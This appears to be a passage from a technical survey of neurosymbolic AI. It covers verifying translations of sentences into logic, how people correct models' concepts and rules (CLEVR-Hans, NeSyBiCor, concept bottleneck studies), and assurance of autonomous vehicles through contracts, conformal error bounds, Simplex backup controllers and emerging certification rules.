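For "every student read a book", the tool derives one formula in which the students may have read different books and another in which they all read the same one. It certifies a translation that matches either formula. It rejects a translation only after checking it against every interpretation of the sentence that the tool can handle, and gives no verdict if the search is incomplete.

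To test the method, the researchers created 2,000 pairs of long sentences and formulas. Half of the formulas were correct, and the other half contained one deliberate error, such as a missing "not":

| Method | Correct formulas accepted | Wrong formulas rejected |
|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100% | 100% |
| Best language-model judge (Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters) | 98.8% | 49.9% |
| Back-translation with a solver | 0.9% | 98.8% |

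FOL-Proof also served as a filter in front of a reasoning program, which answered a question only if FOL-Proof had certified every sentence involved. Every answer the program gave on three standard benchmarks was correct, but it answered only 25.5%, 70.2% and 56.7% of the questions.

The guarantee depends on the grammar allowing only readings that people would accept. For sentences like "some car is not red", the tool certified a formula meaning "no car is red", which the grammar allows but hardly anyone would intend. For a truly ambiguous sentence, the tool can confirm that a translation is possible, but not that it is the one the writer meant.

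FOL-Proof is also far from handling a traffic code. It covers a limited range of English and a logic without arithmetic or temporal operators, so it could not express "more than 12 months" or "eventually stopped". Long sentences can have thousands of grammatical analyses. For laws and company policies, short generated cases currently seem more practical, especially if a person who knows the rule, rather than another language model, judges them.

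## People correcting a model's concepts and rules

A person who reviews a translated rule can correct it before any system uses it. People find other mistakes only after training, when a model misclassifies an image and they can trace the error to its concepts or rules. Alongside Kautz's six types of neurosymbolic system, Mättas and colleagues include a separate type for workflows in which people revise the system.

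### Three kinds of correction

Suppose the braking car drives on towards a person who is pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's rule is to brake for a pedestrian, a stop sign or a red light, but the concept extractor outputs only "bicycle" for this image. Most pedestrians in the training images were on zebra crossings, and the extractor learned to rely on the stripes. An engineer who reviews the recording can correct the mistake in three ways:

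| Correction | What the engineer does | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a concept's value | Sets "pedestrian" to true for this image | The decision for this image |
| Editing a rule | Adds "or bicycle" to the braking rule | Every image with a bicycle and none of the other three concepts |
| Giving feedback for retraining | Marks the stripes as irrelevant to "pedestrian" and trains the extractor again | Potentially the concepts in every image |

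Changing the value doesn't change the extractor, which will probably make the same mistake on the next similar image. This fix also requires a person with time to look at each case, which is realistic for a doctor reading a scan but not in a moving car. Editing the rule makes the car brake for parked bicycles too. Retraining addresses the cause of the mistake, but it can introduce new errors, and the engineer has to check whether it worked.

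### The grey cube in CLEVR-Hans

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, studied feedback for retraining. They created CLEVR-Hans, a collection of computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Its name refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. The smaller version of the dataset has three classes:

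- **Class 1** contains a large cube and a large cylinder. In the training images, the large cube is always grey.
- **Class 2** contains a small sphere and a small metal cube. In the training images, the small sphere is always metal.
- **Class 3** contains a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere.

The grey cube and the metal sphere are confounders, meaning they appear with the class in the training data but do not define it. In the test images, the large cube can have any colour and the small sphere can also be rubber, so a model that relies on the confounders will make mistakes.

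The model's first neural part turns a picture into a table with one row per object and entries for its shape, size, colour, material and position. The second neural part classifies the picture from this table. A method called integrated gradients then estimates how much each entry contributed to the decision. If "grey" contributed strongly to a decision for class 1, a user can see what went wrong. A heat map of the important pixels would highlight the cube, which is the right object, but wouldn't show whether its colour or its shape mattered.

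The user's feedback becomes an extra term in the training loss. For a rule such as "never rely on grey", the loss is:

loss = classification error + λ × sum of (sensitivity to each forbidden entry)²

Sensitivity measures how quickly the logarithms of the class probabilities change when the entry changes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The experiment uses λ = 20, so a sensitivity of 0.5 adds 5 to the loss and a sensitivity of 0.1 adds 0.2. Training therefore makes the model rely less on grey, but the model can still use it a little.

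A user can also mark all the entries that should matter. The extra term then measures how far the model's explanation differs from the user's marks. Stammer and colleagues compared this kind of feedback with feedback on an ordinary image network, for which the user marks the relevant objects in the picture. The table shows accuracy on the test images, averaged over five training runs:

| Model | Feedback | 3 classes | 7 classes |
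|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | None | 70.3% | 84.5% |
| Image network | Relevant objects | 70.8% | 89.3% |
| Model with object table | None | 81.7% | 91.0% |
| Model with object table | Relevant table entries | 91.3% | 95.0% |

Every model was at least 96% accurate on images that still contained the confounders, so an ordinary validation set would not have revealed the problem. With three classes, marking the right objects barely helped the image network, probably because its predictions already depended on the right objects, but for the wrong reason.

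Stammer and colleagues simulated the feedback from the true class rules, as if the user had complete knowledge of the task, and no real users took part. Someone who knew the complete rule for each class could apply it directly to the object table without retraining anything. The experiment shows that training can make good use of perfect feedback, but it did not test whether people would find the confounder or describe it correctly. Most of the remaining errors seem to come from the first part of the model, since accuracy was nearly perfect when the second part received correct tables.

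### A correction that breaks other cases

The rule "never rely on grey" is a more realistic test because the user has to know only one fact. It raised accuracy on class 1 from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The classes are equally large, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%.

These figures are uncertain because results varied by several percentage points between training runs. One possible explanation for the drop is that pictures from the other classes can also contain a large cube. When the model relied on grey, it could easily distinguish most of these pictures from class 1. Without the colour, it also has to detect whether there is a large cylinder.

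Stammer and colleagues introduce their method with a broader rule, "never focus on the color to make your decision". That rule would probably do more harm on this dataset, because the definition of class 3 includes blue and yellow. A user who had looked only at mistakes on class 1 would have no reason to expect this. So after a correction, developers need to measure accuracy separately for each class, including those the correction did not target.

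### NeSyBiCor: from extracted rules to retraining

The researchers planted the confounders in CLEVR-Hans themselves, so they knew what these were. With an ordinary image classifier, a person first has to find out what the network relies on, and extracted rules can help. *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Bias Correction in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues, 2024) builds a correction method, NeSyBiCor, on the rule extraction method NeSyFOLD.

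One of their networks distinguishes desert roads from streets, and one of its extracted rules recognises a desert road by the sky. A person might object that streets have sky above them too. NeSyBiCor turns this objection into retraining:

1. The user lists unwanted and wanted concepts for each class. For desert roads, "sky" and "building" are unwanted, while "ground", "sand" and "desert" are wanted.
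2. For each listed concept, a program finds the filters in the rules that carry its name and averages their responses to the ten images that activate them most. The result is a list of numbers that represents the concept inside the network.
3. The network trains again with an extra loss term, which increases when filter responses resemble an unwanted concept and decreases when they resemble a wanted one.
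4. Every five passes through the training data, the program extracts the rules again and updates the lists of numbers.

The fourth step is necessary because the network can still rely on unwanted concepts after the correction. If the penalty discourages filters that respond to blue sky, another filter may start to respond to dense clouds. Retraining can also introduce an unwanted concept that was missing from the original rules.

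The user has the network retrained instead of editing the rules directly. Deleting the sky rule would stop the system from recognising any desert road that only this rule had covered, whereas retraining may teach the network a replacement, such as a filter for sandy ground.

Padalkar and colleagues themselves chose the concepts and tested the method on six small sets of photographs. The table shows each value before and after the correction. The accuracy and fidelity values are for the extracted rules, and the last column gives the number of conditions in those rules.

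| Classes | Decisions that used an unwanted concept | Accuracy | Fidelity | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert road, street | 46% → 0% | 97% → 97% | 97% → 96% | 10 → 4 |
| Desert road, highway | 46% → 36% | 86% → 86% | 91% → 77% | 27 → 6 |
| Bathroom, bedroom | 11% → 0% | 92% → 93% | 92% → 88% | 23 → 6 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 36% → 1% | 91% → 93% | 93% → 86% | 23 → 9 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 67% → 29% | 79% → 74% | 82% → 78% | 51 → 24 |
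| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 66% → 47% | 86% → 78% | 87% → 74% | 41 → 11 |

On average, the share of decisions that used an unwanted concept fell from 45% to 19%, and accuracy fell from 89% to 87%. The correction removed the unwanted concepts almost completely in three sets, but in the set with kitchens nearly half the decisions still used one, and accuracy dropped by 8 percentage points.

Padalkar and colleagues suggest that a network may lose accuracy on its current data but do better on photographs from other sources. They did not test this, and their test images came from the same collection as the training images. They also warn that banning an essential concept, such as "bed" for bedrooms, can reduce accuracy because the network may have no other way to recognize the class.

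### Checking that retraining obeyed the correction

NeSyBiCor checks the correction by extracting the rules again and counting the unwanted concepts in them. This check examines the part that makes the decision if the rules replace the last layers of the network, but it is much weaker if the developers keep the full network. After the correction, the rules for the kitchen set disagreed with the network on 26% of images, twice as many as before, so the network may still be using walls and floors in ways that the rules do not capture.

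The filter names add more uncertainty. The main filter in the corrected desert road rules is named "ground and road". Padalkar and colleagues think "sand" would describe it better, but the available image labels did not allow that name. A filter could similarly respond to part of the sky without having "sky" in its name.

The CLEVR-Hans test is more convincing because it measures the model's behaviour. If the cube's colour varies at random and accuracy stays high, the model cannot be relying much on grey, whatever its explanations look like. For the desert roads, engineers could replace the sky in each test photograph and count how often the decision changes. They would need new images for every correction, but would not have to interpret any filters.

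### Letting people overwrite concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, a person can correct the concepts predicted for a single input without retraining the model. Koh and colleagues introduced these models in 2020. The first part, g, turns an input x into concepts c = g(x), and the second part, f, computes the answer y = f(c) from the concepts alone. If a person replaces c with corrected values c′, the model returns f(c′).

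Suppose a model distinguishes two species of sparrow by adding 2 points for a striped chest and subtracting 1 for a warm-coloured eyebrow. It answers "Savannah sparrow" if the total is positive and "Le Conte's sparrow" otherwise. For a Savannah sparrow with both features, the model detects the eyebrow but misses the stripes, so the total is −1 and it wrongly answers "Le Conte's sparrow". When the user switches on "striped chest", the total becomes 1 and the answer changes to "Savannah sparrow".

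In the original experiments, such corrections made the model more accurate, but a program supplied them from the true labels, as Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Real users may overlook errors or make new ones.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested these models with 705 people recruited online. One group of 363 decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using cues such as "time pressure". Another 342 told the two sparrow species apart. Each person judged ten items, of which the model had classified eight correctly, and received one of four levels of support. The table shows how often people were right:

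| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The same, and people could change the concepts | 83% | 83% |

People with the full system did only slightly better than the model alone, which would have scored 80%. The three groups with support did not differ significantly in overall accuracy on either task.

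About a third of the people who could change concepts never did so. Those who did were 86% accurate on the birds, significantly more accurate than people who saw only the answer. These users may have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the whole gap, because leaving out the inactive users made no difference for the emails. They conclude that changing concepts helps most when the task is hard and the concepts are easy to see.

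### When people correct the wrong thing

In the bird study, people changed 33% of the concepts that the model had wrong and 5% of those it had right. For the emails, they changed 22% and 9%. Although people changed wrong concepts at a higher rate, they can still introduce more errors than they fix, because models usually get far more concepts right than wrong. Suppose 10 out of 100 concepts are wrong. At the rates for the birds, people would correct about 3 of the 10 and make 4 or 5 of the other 90 wrong. At the rates for the emails, they would correct about 2 and make about 8 wrong.

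If every change were final, people would make the birds' concepts more accurate only if the model had more than about 13% of them wrong. For the emails, the threshold would be 29%. Some changes were probably experiments to see how the model would react, which would make these thresholds too high. They still suggest that developers should not automatically use every change as a new training label.

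Experts may recognise concepts better, but this does not always improve the result. Furby and colleagues asked 12 doctors and trainees with experience in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each, with help from a concept bottleneck model. Seven of them changed concepts, 93 times in total. The changes generally maintained or improved the concepts' accuracy, but only 14 altered the model's diagnosis. The model apparently gave little weight to the features the doctors cared about.

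Participants who changed concepts were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not. The study had 12 participants, too few to detect a modest benefit, and no group that worked without the model. In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with a model's advice. Seeing the model's concepts improved their play, but changing the concepts did not significantly improve it further. In related work that Michel--Delétie and Sarker cite, explanations helped novices work with an AI system but did not necessarily help experts.

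### Reviewing an edited rule

Editing a rule has a more predictable effect than retraining, because a program can compute exactly which decisions change. Adding "or bicycle" to the braking rule gives it four concepts, which can be present or absent in 16 combinations. The decision changes in only one of them, when there is a bicycle but no pedestrian, stop sign or red light. The engineer can then consider whether the car should brake in that situation.

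There is some evidence that people can usefully edit neural models of this kind. Furby and colleagues cite research in which participants removed misleading concepts from models similar to concept bottleneck models. Removing the concepts participants chose worked better than removing random ones and only slightly worse than further training.

People find it hard to see what an edit to a longer rule does. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) studied this problem for cloud access policies, which determine who may open which files. Their study did not involve judging a neural network, but the reviewing task is similar.

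Their tool, PolicySummarizer, turns a policy into an automaton that accepts exactly the permitted requests, and derives a pattern that describes the permitted files. Such patterns can be unreadable. In one example, the pattern had more than 4,000 characters, although the policy only made a musician's songs and lyrics public. A language model therefore writes a shorter version, and the tool calculates how well the two agree:

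similarity = file names that match both patterns / file names that match at least one

The count includes names up to a fixed length. If the similarity is below a threshold the user chooses, the tool shows the long pattern instead. To compare two policies, it describes the files that only one of them makes available.

The study had 41 participants, including graduate students and current or former software engineers. They described what a policy allowed and listed the files that became available or unavailable when someone rewrote a policy. They did both tasks first with the policy's source text and then again with the tool.

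| Question | Correct with source text | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Which files does the policy make available? | 25 of 41 (61%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| Name one available file outside a given folder | 29 of 41 (71%) | 35 of 41 (85%) |
| Which files became available? | 18 of 41 (44%) | 39 of 41 (95%) |
| Which files became unavailable? | 16 of 41 (39%) | 38 of 41 (93%) |

The improvement on the last question is the study's main result. The two policies looked different but allowed the same requests, so the correct answer to both questions about changes was "none". When reading the source text, most participants reported changes that did not exist. The tool essentially gave participants the answer, so the study shows that people can read the tool's summaries, but not that they would make good decisions about a real change.

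All the participants used the tool second, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone would have raised the last score to at most 28 or 29 out of 41. The study also covered only two situations, and the participants had only moderate experience with Amazon's cloud services.

For a neural model, a summary like this could describe a change only in terms of concepts. The engineer could learn from it that the car will now brake for a lone bicycle, but not how many parked bicycles the car will pass or how often the extractor will misclassify a railing as a bicycle.

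### Reviewers' time and disagreement

Giving feedback on individual images takes a lot of time. The smaller CLEVR-Hans dataset has 9,000 training images, so a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need 25 hours. A general rule such as "never rely on grey" takes one sentence to write, but it can affect classes that the reviewer never looked at.

Good summaries can also save time. Participants took an average of 186 seconds to compare two policies using the source text and 106 seconds using PolicySummarizer, though they had already seen the policies before using the tool. Bogani and colleagues showed people only six concepts to avoid overloading them, and Furby and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred to see no more than 32.

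Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Padalkar and colleagues listed "cabinet" as an unwanted concept for kitchens, although many people would think it sensible to recognise a kitchen by its cabinets. Whether an email creates "time pressure" is partly a matter of opinion. A developer who collects feedback from several people therefore needs a way to resolve their disagreements before retraining, and none of these experiments tested one.

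The labels used to judge corrections can be wrong. The bird dataset assigns concepts to whole species, so a sparrow photographed from behind can have the label "striped chest" even though its chest is not visible. Bogani and colleagues avoided such pictures and checked the labels of the rest by hand. Without that check, the study would have marked a user wrong for correctly switching off "striped chest".

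## A 2026 proposal for assuring whole vehicles and robots

An engineer who has corrected the braking car's concepts and rules still has to show that the whole car is safe. Parts that each work as designed can still cause a crash together, for instance if the camera software measures distances from the windscreen and the planner treats them as distances from the bumper. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for this problem, the Foundation Model Assurance Stack. The paper is a research agenda and contains no experiments. It grew out of a research seminar, and its fourteen authors work at universities and at the Japanese company TIER IV.

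The proposal holds that nobody can currently verify a large foundation model, so a vehicle's safety should not depend on one being right. It allows foundation models to describe the scene and draft specifications and tests, but simpler components, which engineers can check, limit what the learned parts can make the vehicle do.

### One pedestrian, from camera to brakes

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) and a pedestrian is standing in its lane. In the proposed design, the detection passes through five steps:

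1. A vision-language model adds the pedestrian to a symbolic world model, an explicit description of the scene such as a scene graph. The entry might be "pedestrian, in the car's lane, 21 metres ahead".
2. The entry also carries a time, a coordinate system, an error bound of, say, 2 metres, and the conditions under which that bound holds, such as daylight. If the conditions fail, the component has to output "unknown" or flag the entry as unreliable.
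3. A planner uses the world model to propose an action, such as slowing down or steering around the pedestrian.
4. A monitor checks that the action keeps the car within its safety limits and that the conditions from step 2 still hold.
5. If either check fails, a shield changes the action, or a simpler, verified controller takes over and brakes.

Engineers use the same world model to test the car before it goes on the road. A test can move the pedestrian behind a parked van, rather than change pixels, and then check the car's behaviour against a written rule. Zheng and colleagues cite TARGET, which builds such scenarios from traffic rules, and SAFE, which builds them from accident reports. They propose measuring coverage by which objects, relations and events the tests include, and testing most heavily near the limits of what the engineers have verified.

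Language models can draft the rules, tests and proofs, but a separate program has to check each draft. As with the translated laws and policies, the program can confirm that a proof is valid but not that a formula means what the lawmakers intended.

### Contracts between components

The stack connects components through assume-guarantee contracts. A contract consists of an assumption A about a component's inputs and surroundings, and a guarantee G about its behaviour. A component meets its contract if G holds whenever A holds. For the pedestrian, two contracts might be:

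| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Daylight, pedestrian within 50 metres | The world model contains the pedestrian, with a distance error of at most 2 metres |
| Emergency braking | Distance error of at most 2 metres, speed of at most 10 m/s, brakes that slow the car by 5 m/s² | The car stops before it reaches a standing pedestrian |

The perception guarantee supplies the first assumption of the braking contract, so engineers can verify the braking controller without looking inside the network. As in the earlier car-following example, the car needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s. The measured distance may be 2 metres too long, and the car moves another metre between frames at 10 frames per second. The controller therefore has to brake as soon as the measured distance is 13 metres or less.

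Contracts also reduce the work needed after an update. If a new perception network still meets the old contract, the braking proof remains valid. If its error can reach 4 metres, the contracts no longer fit together, and the engineers have to raise the braking distance to 15 metres and prove the guarantee again.

The perception contract is much harder to establish, because "pedestrian" and "daylight" have no definition in terms of pixels. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that later reasoning can be formally correct even when the world model omits a pedestrian. The conversion into symbols can also lose information, for example by turning "pedestrian, 60% likely" into a plain "pedestrian" or into nothing. They want every interface to pass on its uncertainty, but they list doing this through a whole chain of components as an open problem.

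### Conformal bounds on perception error

Engineers who cannot prove a 2-metre bound for every image can estimate one from data. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for doing this with few assumptions. The engineers measure N errors on a calibration set, sort them by size, and use the k-th smallest as the bound:

k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

A new error then stays within the bound with probability at least 1 − α. For example, suppose the engineers take one random frame from each of 99 drives and choose α = 0.01. Then k = 99, so the bound is the largest of the 99 errors. An error from a new drive is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 errors, so it has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the bound.

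This argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption is reasonable for frames from separate, similar drives, but not for successive frames of one drive.

### From one frame to a whole drive

At 10 frames per second, an hour contains 36,000 frames. If a bound holds in 99% of them, the error would still exceed it in 360 on average.

These failures are more dangerous when they occur in consecutive frames. A single error may do little harm if the network gets the next frame right. But successive frames look almost the same, so a network that misjudges a pedestrian in dark clothes will probably do so again a tenth of a second later. Ten bad frames in a row last one second, in which the car travels 10 metres.

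Clustering also makes it impossible to calculate the risk of a whole drive from the 99% alone. If failures were independent, a stretch of 90 frames would have a 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of containing no failures. If each failure fell in a different stretch, the chance could be as low as 10%. If failures filled a few stretches completely and never occurred elsewhere, it would be 99%.

The union bound's guarantee holds for any pattern of failures because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the chances for the individual frames. To keep the total below 5% over 90 frames, each frame's bound may fail with probability at most 0.05/90, or about 0.06%. The conformal formula then needs at least 1,799 calibration drives to produce any bound. For a one-hour drive, it would need 719,999 drives of an hour each, or about 82 years of driving.

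A better approach is to record only the largest error in each drive and apply the formula to those numbers. The errors within a drive can then depend on each other in any way, as long as the drives are exchangeable. However, one difficult stretch of road can determine the bound for the whole drive.

Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, reduce this problem by dividing the possible positions into regions, each with its own error bound. With M regions, each bound may fail in at most a fraction α/M of drives, so all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − α. Reachability analysis then calculates every state the vehicle could be in after each step if the errors stay within the bounds. If the bounds hold for the whole drive with 95% probability, the vehicle stays within the calculated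 states with at least 95% probability.

### Results for a simulated car

Waite and colleagues tested the method on mountain car, a standard simulation in which a weak car has to swing back and forth to get up a hill. A network estimated the car's position from a blurred image, and a second, small network controlled the engine. They simulated 4,000 drives, used 500 to choose the regions and 1,500 to calculate the bounds, and kept the rest for testing. The table shows the widest range of possible positions that the analysis calculated at any of the 90 steps, on a track 1.8 units long.

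| Error bounds | Widest range | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One bound for all positions | 0.939 | 1,066 seconds |
| A different bound for each time step | 0.225 | 1,044 seconds |
| Three regions | 0.203 | 2,084 seconds |
| Seven regions | 0.115 | 5,249 seconds |

With a single bound, the analysis could only narrow the car's position to about half the track, which is useless for a safety proof. Using seven regions narrowed it to about 6% of the track, but the analysis took five times as long because it has to split whenever the car could be in more than one region.

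In a follow-up, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) let the car start from a wider range of positions. The best version with seven fixed-confidence regions took 256 hours to analyse, compared with about 48 for the bounds that vary over time. The errors stayed within that version's bounds throughout 95.2% of 2,000 test drives, close to the 95% target. The paper also reports smaller ranges for a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner.

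These guarantees apply only to drives like those in the calibration set. The position network had not seen blurred images in training, but the calibration drives contained the same blur as the test drives. Snow that appeared only after calibration would invalidate the bounds. The controller also received the car's true speed, and the analysis used an exact model of the car's motion. A 95% guarantee allows the bounds to fail in one drive in 20. Not every failure would cause an accident, but that rate is far too high for road traffic.

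### Switching to a backup controller

The stack's final safeguard is the Simplex design, which Lui Sha described in 2001. A high-performance controller normally drives while a monitor checks it, and a simple controller takes over when the monitor's checks no longer justify relying on the first one. The simple controller can drive badly otherwise, as long as engineers can prove that it keeps the vehicle safe. A shield, by contrast, can correct a single action and leave the original controller in charge.

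The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. In the pedestrian example, the learned planner can choose any action while the measured distance is above 13 metres, but the emergency brake has to take over at 13 metres. The monitor can also calculate the vehicle's possible future states during the drive, provided the calculation finishes in time.

The contracts' assumptions also need monitoring. If the 2-metre error bound applies only in dry weather, the proof about braking no longer applies once rain begins. Switching at the first drop of rain would make the car nearly unusable, so engineers need a threshold. Zheng and colleagues suggest setting such thresholds through tests near known failures, but stress that a threshold found this way is not a formal guarantee.

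Simplex, like a shield, does not help with a missed pedestrian if the monitor and the backup controller use the same world model as the planner. A separate laser scanner that detects any obstacle could help, though engineers would then have to decide what the car should do when the sensors disagree. A safe backup action may also be hard to find. A car that brakes sharply can be hit from behind, and a drone has to hover or land instead of simply stopping.

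### Parts that already exist

Zheng and colleagues point to several systems that implement pieces of the stack, although they do not report measurements for them:

- Neurosymbolic behaviour trees arrange a robot's conditions and actions in an explicit tree, in which some nodes are neural networks. In 2025, Serbinowska and colleagues showed how to verify temporal-logic properties of such trees, including that something bad never happens and that something good eventually does. *BehaVerify* (2026) presents a verification tool for behaviour trees more generally.
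- Scenario-based compositional verification, which Watson and colleagues described in 2025, uses a separate probabilistic description of the perception network for each set of conditions. If a network misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 5% at dusk, for example, a single average would hide the difference.
- Tran and colleagues verified neural controllers together with models of the machines they control in 2019. One of their cases was an emergency braking system, which makes it the closest of these examples to the braking car.
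- NeuroSymLand helps a drone choose a landing site. It turns the output of a perception network into facts with probabilities and applies safety rules to them.

The US defence research agency DARPA funds a programme with similar aims, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications* (2024) describes it as an effort to build trustworthy systems by combining symbolic reasoning with learning from data. The programme was then in its early stages, and the uses the paper mentions, such as autonomous systems and mission planning, were still only hoped for.

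Nobody has yet shown how to combine all these kinds of evidence for a complete vehicle. Zheng and colleagues warn against merging proofs, statistics and test results into a single confidence score. The pedestrian example shows why the assumptions behind each kind of evidence have to stay visible. If the perception bound holds in 95% of drives and the proof about braking is exact, the combined guarantee is still only 95%, and it applies only to drives like those in the calibration set.

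### What certifiers ask for in late 2026

Zheng and colleagues leave matching their framework to particular standards for future work, but parts of it resemble what regulators want. In a September 2026 conference paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely within a declared set of operating conditions. This includes representative data, robustness tests, a realistic role for people, and monitoring after deployment. Contracts could help document the operating conditions, and runtime monitors could provide some of the operational data.

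According to the EASA paper, companies may not have to qualify an AI tool, meaning show that the tool itself is reliable, if they fully and independently verify its output. This exception fits the proposal especially well. It could cover a language model that drafts a proof for a separate checker, but not one that drafts an unchecked requirement.

Most of the relevant rules are unfinished or do not yet apply:

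- **European aviation rules.** EASA's first draft, from November 2025, covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, knowledge-based and hybrid systems will follow later. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had still to respond to them.
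- **European aviation guidance.** In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a new issue of its concept paper, which adds symbolic AI and reinforcement learning. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of its opening chapters, reports that combinations of symbolic AI and machine learning are also in scope. The concept paper is not binding.
- **SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324.** This joint standard covers machine learning in aircraft systems. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026 and supporting documents due in June 2027.
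- **ISO/PAS 8800.** This 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles asks manufacturers to derive safety requirements for AI components and to support a safety argument with evidence. It applies to AI in general.
- **The EU AI Act.** The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. For aircraft, these duties take effect through aviation law, and EASA's draft rules are meant to implement them.

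None of these documents appears to accept neurosymbolic evidence by name. The nearest category is hybrid AI, which is a type of system, not a type of evidence. EDA (2025), a European Defence Agency white paper, includes an engineering lifecycle for hybrid AI but is not a certification standard. For now, a manufacturer using the stack would have to present its contracts, error bounds and monitors as ordinary evidence about requirements, robustness and safe operation.
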